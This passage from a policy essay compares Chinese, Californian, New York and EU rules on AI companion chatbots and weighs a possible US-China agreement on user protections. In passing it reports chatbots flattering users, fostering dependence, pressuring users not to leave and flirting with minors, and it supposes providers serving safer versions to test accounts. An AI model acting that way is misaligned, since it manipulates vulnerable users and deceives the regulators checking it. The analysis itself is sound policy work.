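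A challenge to California's 2024 social media law may affect Adam's Law, which borrows that law's age standard for users who send no age signal. NetChoice, a technology trade group, brought the case. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of the 2024 law in place but found it too early to rule on age checks, which weren't due to begin until 2027. Companies could bring a new challenge once the state's final regulations show what those checks require. Both Adam's Law and New York's law say their other provisions should survive if a court strikes one down.

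### Privacy and the role of parents

Laws that protect only minors can also require adults to give up information. The GUARD Act would require an account and proof of age from every user of a companion chatbot, so nobody could use one anonymously. Someone who wants to discuss an abusive marriage or an unwanted pregnancy may have good reasons to avoid leaving a record that identifies them.

The bill would limit what data companies collect, ban them from sharing or selling it, and let them keep it only as long as reasonably necessary. New York generally requires providers to delete age data immediately after a check. Such rules reduce the risk of a leak, but California's age signal requires much less information. California also gives providers the option of protecting everyone, so adults who accept the limits can avoid age checks altogether.

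Other critics object to the role these laws give parents. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this complaint about another federal bill. Adam's Law lets parents change the default settings, but a 17-year-old whose parents won't link an account has the same limits as a 10-year-old, except that the 17-year-old can continue stored conversations. A state could let older teenagers change some settings themselves, such as the daily limit, while keeping the protections against sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.

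## How Chinese and Western requirements compare, rule by rule

Chinese and Western lawmakers are reacting to much the same harms, and their rules overlap more than one might expect given their political systems. The table compares China's Interim Measures with the laws of California, New York and the European Union. New York's column combines its October 2026 law with an earlier one that took effect on 5 November 2025. The earlier law made New York the first state to regulate AI companions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The European column draws on the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

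"Same" means the jurisdictions with a rule require essentially the same thing, "similar" means they pursue the same aim by different means, and "opposed" means they settle the same question in opposite ways. The year 2027 in brackets marks rules that have not yet taken effect.

| Subject | China | California | New York | European Union | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | To all users | To anyone who could reasonably be misled | To all users, at the start and every three hours | To all users, unless obvious | Same |
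| Break reminders | Every two hours, all users | Every three hours for known minors; default time limits instead (2027) | No specific rule | No specific rule | Similar |
| Flattery and induced dependence | Ban for all users | Reasonable measures for minors (2027) | Ban on flattering minors (2027) | Ban on manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Similar |
| Crisis response | Calm the user, encourage them to seek help, intervene if life is at risk | Published protocol, referral to a crisis service | Detection of risk, referral to a crisis service | No specific rule | Same |
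| Alerts to family | Duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact, even for adults | For minors, tell a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line (2027) | No express duty | No specific rule | Opposed for adults, similar for minors |
| Romantic role-play with minors | Ban on virtual partners | Reasonable measures against romantic interest (2027) | Ban on claiming a personal relationship (2027) | No specific rule | Same |
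| Age checks | "Effective measures", method left open | Age signal or other evidence, or protection of everyone as a minor (2027) | Proof of age before adults get restricted features (2027) | No chatbot rule, but privacy regulators can act | Similar |
| Parental controls | Alerts, usage overview, character blocks, spending limits | Linked parent can change default limits (2027) | No express duty | No specific rule | Similar |
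| Ease of exit | Stop when asked, no attempts to keep the user | Reasonable measures against discouraging minors' breaks (2027) | No express rule | Ban on manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Similar |
| Use of intimate data | Separate consent before training on sensitive data | Rights to delete data and limit use of sensitive data | No use of minors' personal details from earlier sessions (2027) | Legal ground for any use, stricter rules for health data | Similar |
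| Enforcement | Regulators and app stores | Prosecutors, injured users and auditors | Attorney general | National authorities | Similar |

### The less obvious verdicts

The jurisdictions differ most clearly on family alerts. Suppose a 30-year-old woman tells her companion app that she is about to take her own life. In China, the provider must contact the person she named when she registered, even if she objects. In California or New York, it must refer her to a crisis service. The chatbot laws there leave it to her to decide whether to tell anyone else, although they don't forbid the provider to contact her family. In the EU, the provider would need a legal ground under the GDPR to pass on such sensitive information. The gap is smaller for minors, although California makes an exception for dangerous parents and China doesn't.

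China's ban on flattery protects adults, while California and New York protect only minors. American law doesn't leave adults entirely to their own choices, though, because families and state attorneys general are suing OpenAI over flattery, and a ruling in their favor could restrict it for everyone. American providers have to guess what a jury will decide, while Chinese providers have a written ban to follow, though a vague one.

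China, New York and California all require providers to recognise when a user is in crisis and direct them to help. China's rule also covers serious financial loss. New York's first bill, in March 2025, covered physical and financial harm to other people, but legislators later removed both. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational people?"), a 2026 paper by Xin Yanyan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes these changes to the New York bill. From July 2027, Californian providers must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the data. China's safety assessments also cover crisis handling, but the Interim Measures don't require anyone to publish the assessments.

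China bans services that offer minors AI romance, whereas California requires providers to take reasonable measures to prevent it, so an isolated failure in California might not break the law. Still, by July 2027 no provider in China, California or New York will be allowed to offer a 15-year-old an AI boyfriend.

Chinese and Western approaches to age checks are almost opposite. New York requires a more private option, while Chinese accounts can usually be traced to a real identity. But China's real-name system comes from other laws, and the Interim Measures don't specify how to identify minors. California's age signal also comes from a separate law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

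Parents have different powers in the two systems. In California the limits are on by default, and a linked parent can relax them. China requires providers to give parents tools for adding limits, such as blocking a particular character. The draft of China's rules would also have let guardians demand deletion of a child's chat history, but the final text dropped this.

China and Europe generally require a company to have a justification before it uses sensitive conversations, while California lets users object afterwards. New York's rule on chatbot memory for minors could conflict with a Chinese rule that expects providers to notice when a user is becoming dependent, which usually means comparing the user's behaviour from one week to the next. A company that offered the same teenage version in both markets might struggle to obey both rules.

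### Liability and prescription

A state can make companies pay for harm and let them decide how to prevent it, or it can tell them which precautions to take. Singer and Sheehan drew this distinction in February 2026 between California's SB 243 and China's draft. SB 243 contained some technical requirements, but on self-harm it relied largely on published protocols and users' right to sue. China's draft specified the precautions and left enforcement to the country's internet regulator, the CAC. Singer and Sheehan suggested that liability might work best for continuing harm to individuals and required precautions for larger-scale threats, but noted that nobody had tested either model at scale.

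Liability deters a company only if injured users can prove what harmed them, which is difficult when dependence builds up over a year. Prescribing precautions also has a limit, because it works only if the regulator knows which ones are effective, and none of the trials described earlier tested a two-hour reminder.

The American laws of 2026 no longer fit the contrast well. California's Adam's Law sets minors' default time limits in hours, while China's Interim Measures require limits without giving a number. Singer and Sheehan expected technical standards to make China's rules more prescriptive, but those standards were still missing when the rules took effect. On children's use, the California law is therefore more specific than the Interim Measures.

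New York fits the contrast even less. Its 2026 law sets detailed rules and doesn't expressly let families sue. Under its 2025 law, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. China also relies on public authorities, but its regulators can impose penalties themselves, while New York's attorney general has to persuade a judge.

California now combines the two models by letting injured children sue and requiring regular independent audits. An earlier version of the bill required annual audits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*.

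Early experience suggests that either lawsuits or regulation can lead companies to withdraw whole features. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide, days before the trial of a case brought by New Mexico and about a week before another trial in Los Angeles over social media addiction. In March, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, as Xin and colleagues report, roughly 200 times the largest fine under the Interim Measures. In China, ByteDance and Alibaba shut down their custom characters on the day the rules took effect.

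The American trials concerned social media, and the timing doesn't prove why Meta acted. But if lawsuits influenced the decision, they brought about a change for users who would never have sued, which people usually associate with regulation.

### Individual choice and social values

Xin argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value embedding and procedural defense", 2026) that the 2025 laws of New York and California treat AI as a neutral tool and the user as a rational individual. Under this approach, people who know that their companion is a machine can decide for themselves how close to get to it, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Xin says China's draft instead treats users as vulnerable people with ties to family and society, and expects companies to build social values into their products.

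The wording of SB 243 supports this reading, since its general duty to disclose depends on whether a "reasonable person" would be misled. The bill's history also supports it. The January 2025 version required providers to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the service more. It also required outside audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify government intervention, and business groups opposed the cost of audits. Legislators removed both requirements.

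But this history also weakens Xin's argument. If the bill's sponsor wanted stricter rules and dropped them under pressure, the 2025 law reflects a political compromise at least as much as a belief in rational users. A year later, Adam's Law brought back independent audits, and both states restricted flattery and claims of feeling toward minors. These rules clearly rest on a view of how a machine should treat a child. Asia Times described the American approach as "disclosure rather than intervention", which was a fair summary of much of the 2025 legislation but no longer describes the rules for children.

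Xin's contrast still holds fairly well for adults. China's written rules protect them against induced dependence, while American chatbot statutes mostly give them a notice that they are talking to an AI and a referral in a crisis. Xin and colleagues argue that a notice can correct a user's mistaken belief that the chatbot is a person but can't stop an unhealthy attachment from forming. The experiments on flattery offer some support, because telling people that advice came from an AI didn't make them less easily swayed. The Fudan team recommends "protective friction", such as cooling-off periods and limits on late-night use. These might help some adults but would also interrupt people who have nobody else to talk to at night.

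The First Amendment explains part of the difference. As Xin notes, the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that the amendment protects social media platforms' choices about which posts to show, which makes it harder for legislators to regulate how a product works. Even a California legislator who shared the Chinese view of adult users might therefore be unable to turn it into law.

Some of the values in the Chinese rules also have little to do with wellbeing. Article 11 requires training data to comply with "socialist core values", in Latham & Watkins' translation. Xin treats the draft's demand for more transparent training data as a deeper form of disclosure, but that demand gives users no right to see the data. The final text, published after Xin studied the draft, leaves more to individual choice. For example, it drops the ban on imitating an older user's relatives.

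The contrast also doesn't apply to the whole of the West, because the EU's ban on exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or economic situation treats some adults as vulnerable too. Xin doesn't regard the differences as absolute. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), Xin describes "a degree of consensus" worldwide on basic principles such as transparency and privacy.

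### What each side has borrowed

There is fairly good evidence that China has learned from American rules. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese AI policy experts follow US regulation closely and often adapt the parts they find useful. The CAC published its draft less than eleven weeks after California enacted SB 243, and both texts combined notices that the user is talking to an AI with break reminders and help in a crisis.

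The CAC's revisions to its draft may be another sign of borrowing. The draft's definition didn't list exempt services, but the final text's does. New York's 2025 law had already excluded customer service systems and tools for efficiency or research. However, any regulator that wanted to spare low-risk tools might have chosen the same ones without copying.

Chinese scholars borrow more openly from foreign law. 董 and 汪 use the criteria in California's and New York's laws to propose a clearer definition for China. Their draft exempts video game characters that discuss only the game and avoid risky subjects such as self-harm, closely following California's exemption. They also cite the broader lists of vulnerable groups in EU and Vietnamese law to argue for protecting people with mental illness.

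American research is also cited in the Chinese debate. Xin refers to experiments by De Freitas and colleagues on companion apps that send users pleas to stay, and expects China's rule on easy exit to curb the practice. The citation doesn't show that the CAC relied on those experiments when it wrote the rule.

There is no comparable evidence that American legislators have borrowed from China. Adam's Law resembles the Interim Measures in its time limits, parental controls and restrictions on romance, and Newsom signed it five months after China published the final text. But its main ideas have American origins. SB 243's first version tried to limit compulsive use almost eleven months before the Chinese draft appeared, and Adam's Law built on the ballot measure proposed by Common Sense Media and OpenAI. Chinese officials and California legislators were also reacting to some of the same deaths,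 and could have arrived at similar rules independently.

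## Whether China and the democracies could easily agree on user protections

China, California and New York have all legislated against AI romance for children, but they have made no agreement with one another, and each could repeal its rule. An agreement between governments could be a binding treaty, a non-binding joint statement or a shared technical standard.

China and the democracies could probably agree quickly on a general statement about protecting children from harmful chatbots. A commitment that required something specific of providers and that other countries could check would be much harder to negotiate, but it would benefit users far more.

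### What governments have already signed

Four international texts come closest to the subject: the Convention on the Rights of the Child (the only binding one), the G20 AI Principles of 2019, UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026).

| Text | United States | China | Closest it comes to chatbots | What it omits about a model's behavior |
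|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed in 1995, never ratified | Ratified in 1992 | Protection from sexual and other exploitation | Everything, since it dates from 1989 |
| G20 AI Principles | Endorsed | Endorsed | Making people aware that they are interacting with AI | Flattery, dependence, crises and romance |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Not a member at the time | Adopted | Guidelines on chatbots and companion robots | How a model should reply to a child or to someone in crisis |
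| Carolina Principles | Endorsed | Endorsed | New rules only where existing law leaves a gap | Everything, since they don't mention AI |

UNESCO's text is the most detailed. It calls on governments to write guidelines on how people interact with robots, including chatbots and companion robots for children and adults. It also calls on them to study how long-term contact with AI affects children, warn the public about treating machines as human, and watch for AI that exploits cognitive biases. Under the Recommendation, users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an imitation, and to ask for a person instead. But nearly all of these tasks fall to governments, and the Recommendation doesn't settle whether a chatbot may tell a lonely user that it loves him, or what it should do when he tries to leave.

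The Recommendation has little influence on the United States, which left UNESCO before the other members adopted it. The United States rejoined in 2023, but the Trump administration announced in 2025 that the country would leave again at the end of 2026.

The United States is also the only UN member that hasn't ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child. American opponents have long argued that the Convention would interfere with parents' authority and with state law, and they could object to an agreement on parental controls for the same reasons. Both the United States and China have ratified the Convention's protocol on child prostitution and child pornography, which could apply to a chatbot that generates sexual images of children but hardly to one that role-plays as a jealous boyfriend.

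The Carolina Principles are the newest of the four. All G20 members endorsed them on 2 September 2026, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Under the principles, governments should apply the rules they already have for each sector, write new ones only for problems existing law can't adequately address, and preserve national sovereignty over emerging technologies. Cooperation between countries should be voluntary.

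These principles discourage laws written specifically for AI, but they don't rule out protecting chatbot users, since a government could fairly argue that a machine that simulates affection is a new problem. China endorsed the principles seven weeks after its Interim Measures took effect and has kept those measures in force, which shows how little such a text restricts the countries that accept it.

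A companion text from the same meeting, the AI Prosperity Objectives of the G20 (2026), recalls the 2019 AI Principles, so the old commitment to telling people when they are dealing with AI still has some standing. APEC (2026), a forum of Pacific economies that includes China and the United States, issued a leaders' declaration at its November summit in Shenzhen. APEC commitments are voluntary, so the declaration doesn't legally oblige any member to regulate chatbots. UN agencies have also published a joint statement on AI and children, but no government signed it, so it isn't evidence of what China or the United States would accept.

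### The US-China AI Dialogue

The US-China AI Dialogue would be the obvious place for the two governments to negotiate something more specific. They held talks on AI risks in May 2024, which led later that year to an understanding that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Formal discussion then stopped for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article published after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During that visit, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose as keeping non-state actors from getting powerful models.

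China and the US held the first session in September during trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

Neither side's public accounts of the agenda mention minors or companion chatbots. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to set up direct alerts about serious incidents. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, listed three likely subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a common way of grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents such as a model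 escaping control, and a wider international role for the discussions. It mentioned deepfakes but not emotional dependence.

The proposals Chinese scholars published in May were similar, covering nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, terrorism and loss of control over AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also included AI's social effects and its ethical and legal problems, which could include companion chatbots, though he didn't mention them.

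It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted it as the exchange. There seem to be no reports of a separate session.

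After Shenzhen, Trump said the two leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't defined "minimum" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent was more specific, saying they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese summary reports only that Xi wanted the countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

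The silence on chatbots suggests that neither government sees them as a problem it needs the other's help to solve. It doesn't show that the two disagree about them, because officials with little time may have started with the gravest dangers.

### Why agreement might be easy

A promise to protect chatbot users would do little to weaken either country's military. Countries can ban AI partners for children without slowing down research, disclosing how many chips they own or admitting inspectors to data centers. Companies would lose some revenue, which governments care about, but letting chatbots flirt with minors gives a country no strategic advantage.

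Existing laws also make agreement easier. By July 2027, providers in China, California and New York will have to prevent their chatbots from engaging in romance with minors, whether or not their governments sign an agreement. A shared minimum standard would require little new engineering from companies that already comply.

Outsiders can also check many promises by talking to the chatbot. If it breaks a rule in a share p of conversations of a certain kind, and the test conversations are independent, then the chance of seeing at least one failure in n conversations is:

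1 − (1 − p)^n

| True failure rate | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The Youth AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, and a government could certainly run a test of that size. A limit on the computing power used to train a model is much harder to check, because outsiders would probably need access to the developer's records or data centers.

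Still, the formula makes testing look easier than it is. Foreign testers may struggle to open accounts on a Chinese app that requires a mainland phone number, and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China. A provider could also identify test accounts and give them a safer version of the chatbot, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to emit less during official tests. Some failures appear only after months of conversation, and others, such as training on private chats without consent, never show up in a conversation. Testing works best for rules about what a chatbot says in recognizable situations, such as a ban on romance with a child, and is poorly suited to rules about gradual dependence.

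### Political control, surveillance and free speech

China's protections for users come with political censorship. The same list in Article 8 of the Interim Measures bans encouraging suicide, inciting subversion and "historical nihilism". Domino Theory describes Chinese AI regulation more generally as combining protection for groups such as children and the elderly with control over the moral and social content of AI. If a joint text condemned "content harmful to minors", Beijing could present its political filters as fulfilling an international promise.

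Democratic governments could avoid this by naming specific behaviors, such as flirting with a child, and stating that the text covers nothing else. That would keep politics out, but negotiators would lose the vague phrases that usually help them agree.

Crisis alerts are harder to separate from surveillance. To alert a relative, a provider has to monitor private conversations for signs of danger and know whom to contact. OpenAI does both for users who choose a trusted contact. In China, the law requires providers to do so even for adults, and the authorities can trace most accounts to a real person. A European government that endorsed mandatory alerts would be supporting a system that can also identify dissidents. Negotiators would probably have to let each country decide when a provider should contact a user's family.

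The Constitution would also limit what the United States could agree to. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that an agreement with a foreign country cannot override constitutional rights. If a state ban on flattery violated the First Amendment, the same ban in a treaty would violate it too. When the United States joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, it made a reservation protecting free speech. It could do that again, but a reservation might exempt American providers from much of what the other countries wanted.

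Ratifying a treaty also requires the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and the president is hostile to regulation. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he opposed strong rules to control AI and wouldn't allow them. Before his September meeting with Xi, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Xi urged safeguards at that meeting, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

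Children are a partial exception to this hostility. The House has passed the KIDS Act, and the White House has offered to support child safety laws if Congress blocks state AI laws. But because that offer ties child safety to blocking state laws, the administration might resist an international promise that gave states another reason to regulate chatbots.

Other democracies have more room to negotiate than the United States. EU members, Britain and Australia have ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and their laws generally allow more restrictions on speech than the First Amendment does. China and the EU could therefore reach an agreement without the United States, though they would still have to deal with censorship and privacy, and the agreement wouldn't bind the American government. But the EU can already regulate American chatbots offered in Europe, so it would lose less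 by leaving the United States out than one might think.

### Why mostly domestic harms give little reason for a treaty

Even governments that want the same rule may see no need to promise it to each other. Take two similar countries and a rule that costs each of them c. The rule gives the country that adopts it a benefit of b and gives the other country a benefit of s. A government acting alone should adopt the rule if b is greater than c. If both adopt it, each gains b + s − c. A treaty therefore changes the sensible decision only when:

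b < c < b + s

With air pollution, s can be large, because people in one country breathe the other's smoke. With a chatbot that serves only domestic users, s is close to zero. If a chatbot harms a girl in Chengdu, China can regulate it without US agreement, and a promise from California wouldn't make her safer. This helps explain why governments have passed chatbot laws without first negotiating a treaty.

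Competition could give China and the democracies a reason to coordinate. If a strict rule drives customers to foreign rivals, companies lose fewer of them when the rivals' governments adopt the rule too. But Chinese and American providers don't compete directly for most users in mainland China, so this matters mainly in the United States and other open markets.

Governments sometimes make treaties about how they treat their own people, such as the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The convention gives campaigners a standard to cite when a government falls short. But other countries rarely lose anything when a government breaks such a promise, so they have little incentive to enforce it. An agreement to protect chatbot users could have the same weakness.

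### Exported apps and open models

This argument is weaker for chatbots that operate across borders. MiniMax's Talkie, for example, often pressured users to stay in the farewell tests described earlier, and the Interim Measures apparently don't protect its users abroad. A Chinese rule that covered them would benefit foreigners, so s is clearly above zero in this case.

Even so, the country where the users live can do a lot by itself. It can apply its own laws to the service or press Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. Italy fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, without needing an agreement on chatbots. Fines are harder to collect from a small company with no local office, and an app can return under another name. In those cases, help from the company's home government would be useful.

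The two sides could promise that their providers would give children abroad the same protections as children at home. For China, this would mean extending its bans on offering virtual partners to minors and on delaying users who want to leave. The United States has no comprehensive federal standard for chatbots, so it would have much less to extend. Beijing might reasonably see the bargain as one-sided, even though many foreign parents would welcome it.

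Open models create a different problem because anyone can download and run them. A small company in Texas could build a companion app on a Chinese model without the model's developer finding out. The app would start with any protective defaults trained into the model, though further training can weaken them. It would have age checks, time limits and alerts only if the company added them, because they are part of the app rather than the model.

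If developers promised to train good crisis responses into open models, that would help users of any app that runs those models unchanged. It wouldn't stop a company from deliberately removing the protections, and developers can't recall copies that others have already downloaded. An agreement with the models' country of origin can therefore prevent only part of the harm they cause abroad, and the country where an app operates has to regulate the company that sells it.

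It would also be politically sensitive. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that AI security shouldn't become an excuse for treating civilian AI and open-source models as security threats. She added that China wouldn't accept rules defined by the United States alone. The US government's voluntary program for testing models before release covers only closed models, according to Domino Theory, so a joint rule on how open models should treat users would need new testing arrangements on the American side.

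The incident channel might be more useful than a new rule. If a developer in Hangzhou discovered that a widely copied model gives suicidal users dangerous advice, a quick warning would let companies abroad switch models or add a filter. The warning would reveal no military secret, so it could be a good first test of the channel. However, according to EconoTimes, the governments haven't said publicly which incidents qualify or what should happen after an alert. They may want to reserve the channel for more serious emergencies.

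### Three sample clauses

These difficulties depend heavily on the wording. Each of the clauses below sets a minimum, so countries could keep stricter rules of their own. The first concerns disclosure:

> A provider shall make clear that its chatbot is an AI unless this is obvious, and shall prevent the chatbot from denying it to a user who sincerely asks.

China already requires more than this, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty with the same exception for obvious cases. In the United States, a requirement to give a factual notice about a product is more likely to survive a free speech challenge than a limit on opinions. The Federal Trade Commission could also treat some false claims to be human as deceptive under existing law, the approach the Carolina Principles favor. The word "sincerely" would let a chatbot playing a character in a detective story stay in role, although testers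 would sometimes disagree about whether a question was part of the game.

Governments could probably accept this clause quickly, but it would do little for users, because flattery swayed Cheng's participants even when they knew the advice came from an AI.

The second clause concerns crises:

> When a user clearly expresses suicidal intent, a provider shall ensure that the chatbot encourages them to seek help and refers them to a working crisis service in their country. Each government shall decide whether the provider must contact anyone else.

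The last sentence leaves room for both China's duty to call an emergency contact and American laws that require only a referral, but some objections remain. In 2018 the Supreme Court sided with antiabortion pregnancy centers that California had ordered to post notices about public services, including abortion. A chatbot provider could object to a compulsory referral on similar grounds, but suicide hotlines are much less controversial than abortion, and few companies would want to challenge such a requirement in court.

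Privacy could be harder to agree on. A chatbot can respond to a suicidal message without creating a separate record or showing the conversation to anyone. European negotiators might want the clause to forbid companies and governments from using crisis detection for any other purpose. China might refuse to limit its authorities in this way. Omitting the ban would make agreement easier, but users would have less reason to confide in the chatbot.

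Testers could check compliance by sending the same kinds of messages in each language and calling the phone numbers the chatbots gave. Clinicians from each country would have to help write the messages. DistressBench covered only English, so a joint Chinese and English test would add something new even if the governments never signed the clause. Of the three clauses, this one best balances what governments could accept with what users would gain.

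The third clause concerns romance:

> A provider shall take effective measures to stop its chatbots from engaging in romantic or sexual role-play with anyone it knows, or has good reason to believe, is under 18.

Few politicians anywhere would defend the opposite of this clause, and it avoids two of the main disputes because it doesn't mention flattery or political content. Testers can pose as teenagers and try both direct requests and changes of plot, as reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily did.

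In the United States, though, it is the most open to legal challenge of the three. The government has fairly strong grounds for keeping sexual role-play from children, but a court might treat an innocent romantic story as protected speech. For example, a 16-year-old could ask a chatbot to read Romeo while she practices Juliet for a school play. An exception for schoolwork would allow this, but teenagers would soon learn to describe other requests as homework.

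Governments could also agree on the words "good reason to believe" while disagreeing about whether providers must check users' ages. The wording allows China to rely on real-name accounts and California on signals from phones, but a provider could avoid learning its users' ages and then claim it had no reason to suspect that any were minors. A duty to check would close this gap, but it would also commit every country to age checks, which some adults and civil liberties groups strongly oppose. Without that duty, the clause would be much easier for governments to accept but would protect fewer children.

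A federal administration unwilling to make even these promises could ask companies to make them voluntarily. An American state could also go first. The California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to 玉渊谭天 that his state could build trust and an institutional framework for AI cooperation before the federal government acted.

The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, but California has signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese authorities. It could sign a similar agreement on chatbot tests, and its own laws already cover the subjects of all three clauses, though the rule on romance does not take effect until July 2027. The agreement might annoy the federal government, but researchers could begin comparing results without waiting for the Senate to approve a treaty.

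### Whether success would help with harder problems

Supporters of a modest agreement could argue that it would prepare the two sides for larger ones. Officials would get to know their counterparts, settle on translations of difficult terms and learn how to test each other's products. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder progress. Crisis tests would suit that approach. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has also recommended cooperation in narrow areas where interests overlap, including exchanges on how to evaluate models.

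But the low stakes that make agreement on chatbots easier also make it a poor guide to harder negotiations. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the two governments would accept verified limits on their most powerful models. Suppose also that the chance of their agreeing on user protections is 90% if they would accept those limits and still 70% if they wouldn't, because chatbot rules require them to give up so little. By Bayes' rule, an agreement on user protections would raise the 20% to only about 24%, while a failure to agree would lower it to about 8%. The figures are invented, but they show why a failure to agree on something easy can be more informative than an agreement.

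So far, one agreement does not seem to have led smoothly to the next. A long gap in formal talks followed the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military decisions without first settling anything about chatbots. Three days before they met, Washington announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two governments can evidently agree on a general principle while still competing over the underlying technology.

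A user protection agreement would be better evidence of the two sides' willingness to cooperate if it required them to accept something unwelcome. Almost any government would sign a joint statement about children, so signing one would show very little. If China let foreign clinicians test Doubao and publish its failures, and the United States did the same with ChatGPT, each government would be accepting embarrassment at home and scrutiny from a rival. Verified limits on advanced models would require the same willingness, with far more at stake.
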